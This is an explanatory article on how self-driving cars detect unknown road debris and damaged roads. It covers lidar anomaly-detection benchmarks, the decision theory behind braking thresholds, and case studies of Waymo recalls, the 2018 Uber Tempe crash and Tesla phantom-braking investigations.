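The network gives ladder B similar logits for more than one class, and all four scores are higher than for the car. Ladder A has low logits for every class, but the gaps between them are the same as for the car. Softmax depends only on those gaps, so the maximum softmax and entropy scores are the same for ladder A and the car, and only the maximum logit and energy scores distinguish them. If the network gives an unknown object a high logit for vehicle, as it did with the chair, all four scores fail to flag the object.

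"Rejected by all" (RbA) uses a different kind of network, which outputs a set of masks (outlined regions) and assigns a class to each. The score at a given point is −Σ v_c, where v_c is the masks' combined support for class c at that point, between 0 and 1. Unlike softmax probabilities, these values need not add up to 1, so a point that no mask covers can have almost no support from any class.

All these scores use a network that was trained only to separate known classes. LIDO, the method of Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, changes the training as well. The network describes each laser point with a list of numbers, its feature vector. During training, LIDO averages the vectors of correctly classified points into a prototype for each class and pulls new points of that class towards it. A second branch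 learns to give points of known classes long feature vectors. The final score is

s = ½ · [ s_sem + max(0, 1 − ‖f‖² / r) ]

where f is the point's feature vector in the second branch and r a fixed threshold. The term s_sem is high when the point is far from every prototype and its class probabilities are spread out. LIDO needs no examples of unknown objects for training.

Li and colleagues train their network on artificial unknown objects. Their program raises a random, smoothly shaped lump from the road surface in a real lidar scan and labels it as unknown. The lumps resemble no particular object, which should keep the network from memorising a few kinds of debris. Earlier work used the unlabeled parts of existing datasets, but these contain mostly the same few things, such as rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps. The network also learns a weight that corrects the anomaly score for class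 imbalance, since road and building points far outnumber those on bicycles.

### The measures, and the results on STU

Three measures recur in this research, and they can give very different impressions of the same detector:

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unknown point scores higher than a random known one. Guessing gives 50%.
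- Average precision depends on how many of the flagged points are really unknown. That share is the precision, and the measure averages it as the threshold falls and the detector finds more of the unknown points. Guessing gives the share of unknown points in the data, often well under 1%.
- False positives at 95% recall is the share of known points that the detector wrongly flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unknown ones.

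Nekrasov and colleagues used all three for STU, a lidar and camera dataset with 70 sequences containing unknown objects. They staged 68 of the sequences with items such as buckets, chairs and ladders, and recorded the other two in ordinary traffic. A scan has around 100,000 points, of which a few dozen belong to an unknown object.

The best of their five baselines was an ensemble of three separately trained networks. It reached an AUROC of 86.74%, but its average precision was only 5.17%, and it wrongly flagged 58.05% of known points at 95% recall. Its average precision fell steeply with distance:

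| Distance from the car | Average precision |
|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 7.63% |
| 10–20 m | 8.49% |
| 20–30 m | 3.42% |
| 30–40 m | 0.38% |
| 40–50 m | 0.03% |

The dataset contains objects up to 150 metres away, but the evaluation stops at 50 metres because SemanticKITTI, the main training set, has no labels beyond that. The benchmark therefore doesn't cover the distances that matter most at highway speed. The evaluation also leaves out objects with fewer than five laser points.

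In April 2026, Li and colleagues reported an average precision of 61.31% on the STU test set, more than ten times the previous best. So the baseline methods caused a large part of the early failure, and the laser points within 50 metres contained much more information than those methods had used.

### Evidence from several frames

Most of these methods process each image or scan separately, although a car receives ten or more per second. If its errors were independent, a detector that finds an object in half of all frames would miss it in five consecutive frames only 3% of the time. At 65 mph and ten frames per second, the car travels about 15 metres in five frames. In practice, the errors are rarely independent. A network that misclassifies a chair as a vehicle will probably do so again a tenth of a second later, when the view has barely changed.

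Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, compared methods for single images with methods for video. On the Lost and Found recordings, their own video method, CC-SAM2, was clearly ahead on the three measures for individual pixels:

| | Maximum logit (single image) | RbA (single image) | CC-SAM2 (video) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 90.5% | 87.3% | 98.4% |
| Average precision | 10.4% | 43.0% | 57.8% |
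| False positives at 95% recall | 36.1% | 94.4% | 6.2% |
| Score for whole objects (F1) | 44.3% | 7.5% | 14.7% |
| Consistency between frames | 52.1% | 36.5% | 54.2% |

But simple maximum logit was three times better at outlining whole objects, and almost as consistent from frame to frame. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of video. CC-SAM2 builds on SAM 2, a large segmentation model trained on millions of masks, and some of its advantage may come from that training. On another dataset, SOS, single-image RbA had an average precision of 86%, compared with 57% for M2F-Video, an existing video method. The case for combining frames is strong in principle, but these results only partly support it.

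### Checking candidates with a language-image model

CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, can compare a picture with any written description. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, use it to check possible debris. Their software fills in the outline of the region that an existing network has labelled as road and looks for gaps. A gap may contain debris, such as a box, but it may also contain a car or a pedestrian.

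The software cuts out each gap as a small picture, and CLIP compares it with 19 descriptions of known classes, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If CLIP's confidence in any of them exceeds 0.8, the picture gets a low anomaly score. Otherwise it gets 0.99. The team can also add vague descriptions, such as "something unusual in a driving scene", as alternatives to the known classes.

On 100 images from Lost and Found, the method they built on had an average precision of 17.2%. Their additions raised it to 67.4%, and the vague descriptions raised it further to 75.0%, the highest of the methods they compared. The false positive rate at 95% recall fell from 35.7% to 11.2%, though a competing method trained on artificial anomalies did much better, at 2.5%. The improvement was much smaller on the RoadAnomaly dataset, which has larger and more varied obstacles. Average precision there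 rose from 73.2% to 75.6%.

CLIP can correct a wrong label only if the first network leaves a gap for it to check. If the network labels an armchair as road, it leaves no gap, and this step can't find the armchair.

### DriveOSS

*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, October 2026) combines known classes and unknown objects in one test that includes bad weather. It contains 12,661 lidar frames from 52 driving scenes, with images from six cameras, recorded in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. The unknown objects include cardboard boxes, office chairs, ladders, backpacks, shopping carts and wooden boards. Earlier lidar benchmarks such as STU only separated unknown objects from everything else, while DriveOSS also labels all 19 known classes in the same scenes.

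An object counts as unknown if it falls outside the 19 classes and lies on or right beside the road. The scoring excludes permanent objects away from the road, such as bus shelters. None of the networks were trained on unknown objects, and they were tested in different locations from those used in training.

The last column of the table gives each detector's overlap on unknown objects in the test set, which is the number of correctly flagged points divided by the number of points that were flagged, unknown or both. The team set each detector's threshold so that it caught 95% of the unknown points in a separate validation set. P3Former, LCPS and Mask4Former3D are existing networks to which the team added anomaly scores. The detectors in all four rows use lidar alone.

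| Method | AUROC | False positives at 95% recall | Average precision | Overlap on unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | 91.70% | 32.66% | 4.44% | 1.07% |
| P3Former + RbA | 89.80% | 45.94% | 3.53% | 0.51% |
| LCPS + entropy | 79.76% | 46.95% | 1.38% | 0.61% |
| Mask4Former3D + RbA | 67.91% | 100.00% | 12.57% | 0.32% |

LIDO's AUROC of almost 92% sounds like a detector that nearly works, and an overlap of 1% sounds like one that fails completely. Both figures can be right because unknown points are so rare. The test set has on average 308 of them per frame. Suppose a frame also has 80,000 known points. At 95% recall LIDO catches 293 unknown points and misses 15, but it also flags 32.66% of the known points, or about 26,100. The overlap is then

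293 / (293 + 15 + 26,100) ≈ 1.1%

which is close to the reported 1.07%. For every unknown point it flags correctly, LIDO flags about 89 known ones by mistake. Its average precision of 4.44% looks poor too, but in such a frame guessing would give about 0.4%.

Mask4Former3D with RbA has the highest average precision but also the worst possible false-positive rate. It ranks some unknown points near the top, which raises average precision. But it scores other unknown points so low that a threshold low enough to catch them also flags every known point. A detector like this may notice the easy debris, but no useful threshold would let it find nearly all the debris.

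False alarms also harm the recognition of known objects, because a flagged point loses its class label. LIDO's average overlap on the 19 known classes fell from 40.99% to 22.98% after flagging. It fell from 68% to 39% for cars and from 70% to 0.2% for traffic signs, so LIDO flagged nearly all the sign points it had recognized correctly.

A car couldn't drive with that threshold, since it would find unknown objects everywhere. But the measures are stricter than driving requires. They count a false alarm on a traffic sign as much as one in the middle of the lane. A real car could ignore flagged points away from its path, or wait until several neighbouring points are flagged over a few scans. DriveOSS tests single frames only. Yan and colleagues plan to study methods that use time, and to add occupancy prediction with separate categories for free space, known classes and unknown objects.

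Processing speed is less of a problem than accuracy. LIDO took 68 milliseconds per frame on a powerful graphics card, and a car at 65 mph travels 2 metres in that time. Computing the anomaly scores for the other networks added at most a quarter of a millisecond.

### Why adding cameras did not reliably help

Two of the networks in DriveOSS have versions with and without a camera. On ordinary scenes, adding the camera raised the average overlap on known classes from 51.94% to 54.05% for LCPS and from 34.98% to 48.44% for Mask4Former3D. In the test scenes with unknown objects, it raised the known-class score by only 0.25 percentage points for LCPS and lowered it by 2.65 points for Mask4Former3D.

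Using the camera had mixed effects on the detection of unknown objects. Mask4Former3D's AUROC fell for all five anomaly scores, and with the energy score it dropped from 70.77% to 47.27%, slightly worse than guessing. LCPS's AUROC rose from 46.06% to 74.57% with maximum logit, but fell slightly with maximum softmax and entropy, the two scores that had worked best without the camera.

Yan and colleagues suggest that camera features make the networks more sensitive to changes of place and conditions, and that features suited to known classes don't necessarily separate unknown objects from known ones. This is plausible because the networks are trained to tell known classes apart, such as cars and trucks, and colour and texture help with that. But if the training data contains no ladders, training doesn't prevent the network from giving a ladder almost the same features as a fence, and the extra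 detail from the camera may even make the network more confident in the wrong label.

The experiment was also a weak test of cameras. DriveOSS has six cameras, but both combined networks used only the front image because the joint training data had just one image per frame. The lidar covers the full circle around the car, so its points to the sides and rear had no matching image.

Results on STU give some reason to expect more from cameras. When Nekrasov and colleagues applied methods for single images to the front camera, average precision on the validation set was between 27% and 37%, compared with 6.94% for the best lidar baseline. The comparison is rough because the camera methods covered only the area in front of the car. They also wrongly flagged at least 62% of known points as unknown when set to detect 95% of unknown points. But the images evidently contain information about unknown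 objects that the combined networks in DriveOSS did not use.

### What the benchmarks cannot show about commercial cars

These tables don't measure how often a robotaxi would miss an object. The academic networks were trained on a few public datasets, and DriveOSS contributed only 2,240 training frames. A company can collect far more data from its own fleet, add common debris to its list of classes, use longer-range sensors and combine many frames. Two relevant datasets of real lidar recordings with unknown objects, TOR4D and Rare4D, are also private, according to Mosco and colleagues.

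These advantages suggest that commercial systems do better than the benchmark figures, but the benchmarks are easier than real driving in some ways. The STU team staged nearly all its scenes, drove no faster than 50 km/h while recording them and scored only objects within 50 metres. Yan and colleagues warn that a good result on DriveOSS would not show that a system is ready for the road, because the data cover a limited set of places, sensors and objects.

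Companies usually disclose much less precise information. In October 2026 Tesla moved the closing time of its camera-only robotaxi service in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the main remaining problem at night was pets that are hard to see, "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark", according to Potter, in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*. This suggests that Tesla limits its service partly because its cars struggle with small, low-contrast objects. But without a detection distance or a miss rate, outsiders can't check whether the cars detect such an animal early enough to stop.

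## Deciding whether an object is harmless, and what mistakes cost

After a car detects something in its lane, it has to decide whether to brake. A plastic bag and a rock of the same size can look alike to its sensors, but it should drive over the bag and stop for the rock. The software can't wait until the object's identity is certain, because at 65 mph the car covers 29 metres every second. It has to weigh the consequences of braking for a bag against those of hitting a rock.

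### The braking threshold

Let p be the probability that the object is harmful, C_hit the cost of hitting a harmful object and C_brake the cost of braking for a harmless one. If the car drives on, the average cost is p·C_hit. If it brakes, the average cost is (1 − p)·C_brake, because the braking is wasted only when the object is harmless. The car should brake when driving on would cost more:

p·C_hit > (1 − p)·C_brake

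which is the same as

p > C_brake / (C_brake + C_hit)

If a collision is 50 times as bad as needless braking, the car should brake when the probability that an object is dangerous reaches 1/51, or about 2%. Among objects that only just reach that threshold, 50 out of 51 are harmless, so a car that sometimes brakes for a bag may be following the rule correctly.

More evidence can settle many of these cases. Suppose one in 20 objects of this size is harmful, so p is 5% and the car should brake. If the object then flutters, and bags flutter 50 times as often as rocks and other harmful objects, the odds of harm fall from 1:19 to 1:950. p is then about 0.1%, and the car can drive on. Slowing gently does little harm, so it makes sense at a lower probability than hard braking, and it gives the sensors more time to detect the flutter.

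The formula assumes that braking prevents the collision. If the car detects the object so late that braking only halves the damage, the benefit of braking is halved, and the threshold rises to 1/26, or 3.8%.

### Speed and following traffic

The energy of an impact grows with the square of speed, so a collision at 65 mph releases almost seven times as much energy as one at 25 mph. Needless braking is more dangerous when another car is close behind. The table uses invented values for harm, measured in needless stops on an empty road. The assumed harm from hitting the object grows with the energy, and braking with a car close behind has an assumed 5% chance of causing a rear-end crash as harmful as 200 of those stops.

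| Situation | C_brake | C_hit | Braking threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, nobody behind | 1 | 50 | 2.0% |
| 65 mph, nobody behind | 1 | 338 | 0.3% |
| 65 mph, a car close behind | 11 | 338 | 3.2% |

A following vehicle raises the threshold for hard braking about tenfold, so the same uncertain object can justify hard braking on an empty highway but not in dense traffic. A car that tracks the traffic behind it can adjust for this. If the next lane is free, it may also be able to change lanes, which avoids both hitting the object and braking hard.

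### Why a label is not enough

Even a correct label often doesn't show whether an object is harmless. An empty cardboard box will crumple under the bumper, while the same box full of tools could wreck the car. A plank lying along the lane may pass between the wheels, but if it lies across the lane, the tyres will hit it.

Off-road robots face a similar problem with the ground. For *STONE Dataset*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) recorded a tracked robot driving through farmland, building sites and mountains near Seoul. They point out that a vehicle may be able to cross one area but not another with the same label, such as grass or rubble. In one of their scenes, the robot could drive through one patch of vegetation but not another.

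They therefore judged the ground by its shape. For each small block of terrain, their software measures height, slope and roughness, which together form a vector F. It then compares F with the average μ and covariance Σ of the ground the robot had actually driven over:

D² = (F − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (F − μ)

If D² is too large, the software marks the block as impassable. A Kalman filter applies the same chi-squared test to satellite positions, but this version uses three quantities instead of one, so a 95% cutoff is 7.81 instead of 3.841. The same idea could help a car on a paved road judge whether it can pass over an object. But the test can't distinguish the empty box from the full one, because an object's shape doesn't indicate its weight or hardness.

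### The utility pole and the damage score

On May 21, 2024, a driverless Waymo car pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. It had no passengers, and nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software on all 672 of its cars capable of driverless operation. In the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company explained that such a collision could happen if four conditions held together:

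1. The pole, or a similar permanent object, stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
2. The perception system gave the object a "low damage score".
3. The object was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over beside it.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have reacted to and avoided.

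Waymo's filing did not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do, which corresponds to C_hit in the braking rule. If so, the car could have detected the pole, measured its position correctly and still driven into it. Suppose the software rated hitting an object as only a tenth as bad as braking needlessly. The threshold would then be 1/1.1, so the car would brake only if the estimated probability was above about 91%.

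The first and fourth conditions describe missing protection. A hard edge on the map would have kept the car away from the pole even if the pole seemed harmless, and so would another nearby object that the car avoided. Waymo's software update improved the response to poles, and its map update added hard edges beside the poles. All the affected cars had both updates by June 6, 2024.

The map repair can't help with loose debris such as a ladder. Debris also often lies in a lane with no other object nearby to keep the car away, so the car depends much more on judging it correctly. Because the recall concerned only permanent objects, it doesn't show how well Waymo's cars judge debris.

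### Chains and gates

A second recall, in May 2025, covered software on 1,212 Waymo cars after some had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the agency had asked Waymo about seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo then told it about nine more, the last on December 11, 2024. None of the 16 caused an injury.

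Waymo attributed the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the car responded to the detection. Both are plausible for a chain. Few laser points land on something so thin, and software that does detect it could mistake it for something as harmless as plastic tape. The two faults need different repairs, but Waymo did not say in the filing how many of the 16 collisions each one caused. Another Waymo recall, over flooded lanes, clearly involves the response. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars on faster roads might detect the water and slow down, but not stop.

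Waymo had identified chains and gates as a weakness before NHTSA began its investigation, and was already working on updates. It released the main one on November 7, 2024, and had installed it on the whole fleet by December 26. The company said the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions, but gave no figure. The last of the 16 collisions happened during the installation, and the filing does not list which version that car had.

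### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

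The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". To predict an object's path, it combined the object's past positions with a typical goal for that kind of object, such as following the lane. But every time the label changed, the software discarded the past positions. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary.

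| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
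| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. But a car should also avoid hitting vehicles and bicycles, so the wrong labels alone need not have caused the crash. Losing the record of her earlier positions was more serious, because those positions would have shown that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane.

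Based on the speeds in the NTSB's table, the car was about 50 metres from the pedestrian when it first labelled her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact. Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Even with these limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres, so a correct prediction at that moment would have left about 0.4 seconds to spare.

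By 1.2 seconds before the impact, stopping in time required harder braking than the limits allowed. In such an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. Uber told investigators it added this delay because it worried about false alarms. After that second, the car could not avoid a collision within the limits, and the design did not allow full braking just to make an impact less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and it hit her at 39 mph.

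The delay made this impact much worse. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake on that road at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared. If it had braked that hard after a 0.3-second brake delay, it would have hit her at about 19 mph.

Uber's braking rule reduced needless braking by accepting more collisions, and Uber relied on the operator to prevent them. The operator was looking at her phone. NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from the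 two systems.

Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's past positions when the label changed. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking to soften an unavoidable impact, let braking force build up four times as fast and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of the software and reported that the car would have recognized the pedestrian from 88 metres away and begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

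Uber ran that simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, and the new version included other improvements. The company told investigators that the changes had not increased false alarms, but it had been testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At 45 mph the car would have to react to objects farther away, where its sensors provide less data, so false alarms could be more common.

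### Needless braking

Cars with driver assistance provide far more data on needless braking than robotaxis do. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into sudden slowing, covering 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in the lane. Many of these events happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road, which suggests the software mistook shadows for obstacles.

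NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) closed the case in June 2026 without a recall. After removing duplicates, the agency had reports on about 25,900 cars and had identified no collisions. The slowing did not bring following cars dangerously close, and drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override it. New reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three so far in 2026. Tesla had updated the software in early 2022. Some of Tesla's data also matched its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, though the agency did not conclude that the switch was the cause. The agency noted that closing the case did not mean there was no defect.

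This makes needless braking look fairly harmless, but part of the reason is that a driver was there to override it with the accelerator, which a passenger in a robotaxi can't do.

Automatic emergency braking acts more abruptly. When NHTSA expanded its investigation of Honda CR-V and Accord cars in 2024, it had received 1,294 complaints about needless emergency braking. Of these, 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) for a separate investigation, which covers an estimated 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport cars, records 475 reports, three of them alleging a crash. Honda replied in both cases that some customers may not have understood the system's limits. Many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the problem or had called it normal.

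About 2.4% of the CR-V and Accord complaints alleged a crash, which allows a rough check on the 2% threshold. If the main harm from needless braking is the risk of a crash, and such a crash is about as bad as hitting a harmful object, the threshold comes to 2.3%. The true threshold is probably lower, because drivers are more likely to complain about a crash than about a fright, though it could still be higher on a busy road.

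### A metal ramp at 75 mph

In September 2025, two Tesla enthusiasts set out from San Diego to cross the United States using Full Self-Driving (Supervised). After about 60 miles, the car drove over a metal ramp on the highway at roughly 75 mph. *Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that the car neither braked nor swerved. The impact threw the car into the air and broke a suspension part.

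The repair estimate of more than $22,000 overstates the damage from the ramp. About $17,000 of it was for a new battery, which Tesla supplied under warranty. The old one had developed a fault before the trip, though a technician thought the impact might have made it worse.

The video does not show whether the software missed the ramp or detected it and judged it harmless. At 75 mph the car needs about 127 metres to stop, under the same assumptions that gave 99 metres at 65 mph. Changing lanes might have taken less distance. The driver also failed as a backup. Electrek's *Tesla influencers tried Elon Musk’s coast-to-coast self-driving, crashed before 60 miles* (2025) notes that the passenger saw the debris well in advance, but the driver put his hands on the wheel only at the last second.

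Another owner later completed the crossing, and Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) describes the drive of more than 2,700 miles from California to South Carolina without any intervention. The trip may show little about how the software handles debris, since the car might not have met any in its lane. Even a single deliberate test is more informative. Jalopnik reported that the car-review company Edmunds found that a 2026 Model Y running the latest version of the software did not avoid debris on the road, and the tester had to steer around it.

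### Debris collisions reported to NHTSA

Robotaxis also hit debris. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, a website that republishes the crash reports companies send to NHTSA, lists 2,686 reports involving robotaxis and driver-assistance cars. The table shows 13 debris collisions among Waymo's reports from February 2025 to June 2026, but these are examples, and the full number is probably higher.

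| Collision | Origin of the object | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, February 2025 | Already on the road | Front tyre hit debris |
| San Francisco, February 2025 | Already on the road | Front tyre hit debris at 19 mph; the car stopped, and so did the car behind |
| Atlanta, December 2025 | Already on the road | Front tyre hit debris at 25 mph |
| Paradise Valley, April 2026 | Already on the road | Front tyre hit debris at 36 mph |
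| Los Angeles, April 2026 | Already on the road | Front tyre hit debris at 35 mph |
| Los Angeles, April 2026 | Already on the road | Front tyre hit debris at 19 mph and deflated |
| Mountain View, April 2026 | Already on the road | Front tyre hit debris; the car stopped in its lane, and the collision also involved a passenger car |
| Phoenix, May 2026 | Already on the road | Car steered left at 20 mph but clipped the debris |
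| Mesa, May 2026 | Already on the road | Front tyre hit debris at 45 mph |
| Brisbane, California, December 2025 | Fell from a truck | Collision with a hand truck at 7 mph |
| San Mateo, April 2026 | Flew over the median | Car was slowing from 63 mph when it hit the debris |
| Sunnyvale, May 2026 | Fell from a motorhome | Spare tyre bounced towards the car as it slowed from 26 mph |
| Los Angeles, June 2026 | Came from the opposite side of the road | Car hit a metal pipe at 34 mph |

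In nine of the 13, the debris was already on the road, so earlier detection or better judgement might have prevented the collision. Some of the nine may still have been unavoidable, because the debris had only just fallen or a vehicle ahead had hidden it. Eight of the nine cars hit it with a front tyre, which suggests that most of the objects were low. Low objects are the hardest to detect and the ones a car is most likely to judge safe to drive over. In Phoenix in May 2026, the car evidently detected the debris, since it began to steer around it, but it may have reacted too late or misjudged the width.

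The stops in San Francisco and Mountain View also show that hitting debris can endanger following traffic. A car that drives over an object to avoid braking hard may still end up stopped in its lane.

These reports can't be used to calculate a collision rate, and changes in their number over time would be misleading. Companies at first had to report any physical contact, but since June 16, 2025, they have had to report only incidents above certain thresholds, according to IIHS, a US road safety institute. Many of the reports above were filed because the car was towed, so a robotaxi that ran over a similar object and drove on might not appear. NHTSA also warns that reports may be incomplete or unverified.

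The other four collisions involved objects that fell, flew or rolled into the car's path. A perception system could do little about debris that came over a concrete median at highway speed. In Brisbane, however, the car was following a heavy truck whose trailer door was open when the hand truck fell out. A careful driver might have noticed the door and dropped back before there was any debris to detect.

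## Damaged, flooded and closed roads

Besides avoiding objects, a self-driving car has to keep off roads that are unsafe because of holes, ice or deep water, and off roads that are closed to traffic, even if they are smooth and dry. Three of Waymo's recalls in 2026 concerned such roads, one involving flooding and two involving closed freeway lanes.

### Estimating the drivable surface

The software typically divides the ground around the car into cells and combines several kinds of evidence about each one. Lidar gives each cell's height, and comparing neighbouring cells reveals slopes and kerbs. A neural network labels camera pixels as road, grass or something else, and the software projects those labels onto the ground. The stored map adds the lanes and road edges as they were at the last survey.

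The projection is sensitive to small tilts. A camera 1.2 metres above a flat road views a point 30 metres away at 2.3 degrees below the horizontal. If the software's estimate of the camera's tilt is off by 0.2 degrees, the software may place that point at 33 metres. For a point 60 metres away, the same tilt error can put the distance off by more than 12 metres. Braking or a bump can tilt the car by more than 0.2 degrees, so the software has to correct for tilt continually.

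Even a perfect estimate of shape and appearance doesn't show how slippery the surface is, or how deep the water on it is.

### Potholes

Suppose a pothole is 50 centimetres long and 8 centimetres deep, and a lidar sits 2 metres above the road. On flat ground, the gap between neighbouring rows of laser points at distance d is roughly

Δd ≈ d²·Δθ / h

where h is the sensor's height and Δθ the angle between beams in radians. With beams 0.35 degrees apart, the rows are about 2.7 metres apart at a distance of 30 metres. The chance that one of them lands in the pothole is less than one in five.

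A beam that enters the hole is almost level. At 30 metres it drops only 3.3 centimetres while crossing the 50-centimetre gap, then hits the far wall, so the hole looks less than half as deep as it is. The lidar can reach the floor of the hole only from within h·L/z, where L is the hole's length and z its depth, which works out to 12.5 metres here. With the same one-second delay and braking rate as in the debris examples, a car could stop in that distance only if it were driving at about 17 mph or less. Slowing down or steering around the hole takes less room than stopping.

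Cameras usually sit lower on the car, so they view the hole at an even shallower angle. For the stereo cameras in the Lost and Found experiment, the hole would change the disparity by only about 0.6 pixels at 20 metres. A neural network can instead look for a dark patch with a ragged edge, but shadows, oil stains and fresh repairs are also dark.

Some potholes appear only as a gap in the laser points, because they hold water or because the software discards points below the expected road surface as errors. Dark or wet asphalt also leaves gaps because it reflects little light back to the sensor. Suppose 60% of potholes and 50% of wet patches leave a gap, and wet patches are 50 times as common. Finding a gap then raises the odds of a pothole rather than a wet patch only from 1:50 to 1.2:50.

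Motion sensors detect potholes much more reliably, but only after a wheel has hit one. The car can then report the location to the rest of the fleet. The next car can steer around a hole half a metre wide only if both cars' position errors are smaller than the hole.

### Lane markings that disagree

Cameras find lane markings by their contrast with the asphalt. Wear reduces the contrast, and on a wet night reflected headlights can hide the paint. At roadworks, the old lines, or the scars they leave, may still be visible next to temporary ones that contradict them, and the stored map may show only the old layout.

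Averaging works well when errors are random but badly when two sources contradict each other. Suppose temporary lines shift a lane 1.5 metres to the left while the map keeps the old position. If the software weights the two equally, it aims for a path 75 centimetres from the centre of each lane. A car 2 metres wide in a lane 3.6 metres wide would then have 5 centimetres to spare on one side. The software needs to choose one layout, for example by checking which one matches the cones and the paths of other cars.

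Protections against false satellite signals can cause problems at roadworks if the car's map is outdated. A chi-squared gate that checks lane markings against the old map may reject the correct temporary lines as outliers. LD3, the spoofing defence, could raise a false alarm because the shifted lane seen by the camera doesn't match the map. The car might then stop in the middle of the roadworks.

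### Tyre grip

A car's maximum deceleration on a level road is μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The table uses typical values of μ and assumes the car is travelling at 40 mph and its brakes act after one second.

| Surface | μ | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.8 | 38 m |
| Wet asphalt | 0.5 | 50 m |
| Packed snow | 0.25 | 83 m |
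| Ice | 0.1 | 181 m |

A car can measure the available grip only by using some of it. Cruising uses very little friction, so it gives almost no information about the limit. Braking at 2 metres per second squared without a skid shows that μ is at least 0.2, which rules out the ice in the table but not the packed snow.

A finer method measures slip, the small difference between the car's speed v and the speed of the tyre's surface:

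s = (v − ωr) / v

Here ω is the wheel's rotation rate and r is its radius. For the same braking force, a tyre tends to slip slightly more on a slippery road. But in gentle braking the slip may be only 1%, so a 0.5% error in the speed or the radius can spoil the result. Tyre wear and air pressure both change the radius.

These methods measure the road under the wheels, but the car needs information about the road ahead. An infrared sensor can distinguish clear ice from wet asphalt by comparing reflections at several wavelengths, because ice and liquid water absorb slightly different wavelengths. However, little of the sensor's light returns from a smooth surface far ahead. Air temperature and reports from other cars provide indirect evidence.

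### Water that hides its depth

Still water reflects more light at shallower viewing angles. By the laws of reflection, a camera 1.2 metres above the road sees water 5 metres away reflect about 24% of the light that hits it at that angle, and water 30 metres away reflect about 78%. A puddle 30 metres away therefore shows mostly sky and buildings, and the camera can hardly make out the road beneath it.

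Lidar pulses bounce off smooth water in the same way. Many never return, which leaves a gap in the points. Others hit a wall or a car beyond the water and come back along the same path, so the software places that object below the road surface.

A detailed map offers a way around this problem because it records the height of the dry road. Water settles level, so the software can calculate the depth at the road's lowest point by subtracting the road's height there from its height at the waterline. If the road falls at 2% towards an underpass and the waterline is 15 metres before the lowest point, the water there is 30 centimetres deep. An error of 2 metres in locating the waterline changes the result by 4 centimetres. The method fails if the flood has washed away part of the road.

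Water 30 centimetres deep can make a car hard to control. A 2.2-tonne car with 8 square metres of floor 15 centimetres above the road displaces 1.2 tonnes of water at that depth. Until water leaks in, its tyres carry less than half their normal load and lose grip roughly in proportion.

### The flood recall

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo told NHTSA that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The failure was therefore in how the car responded to the water. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems.

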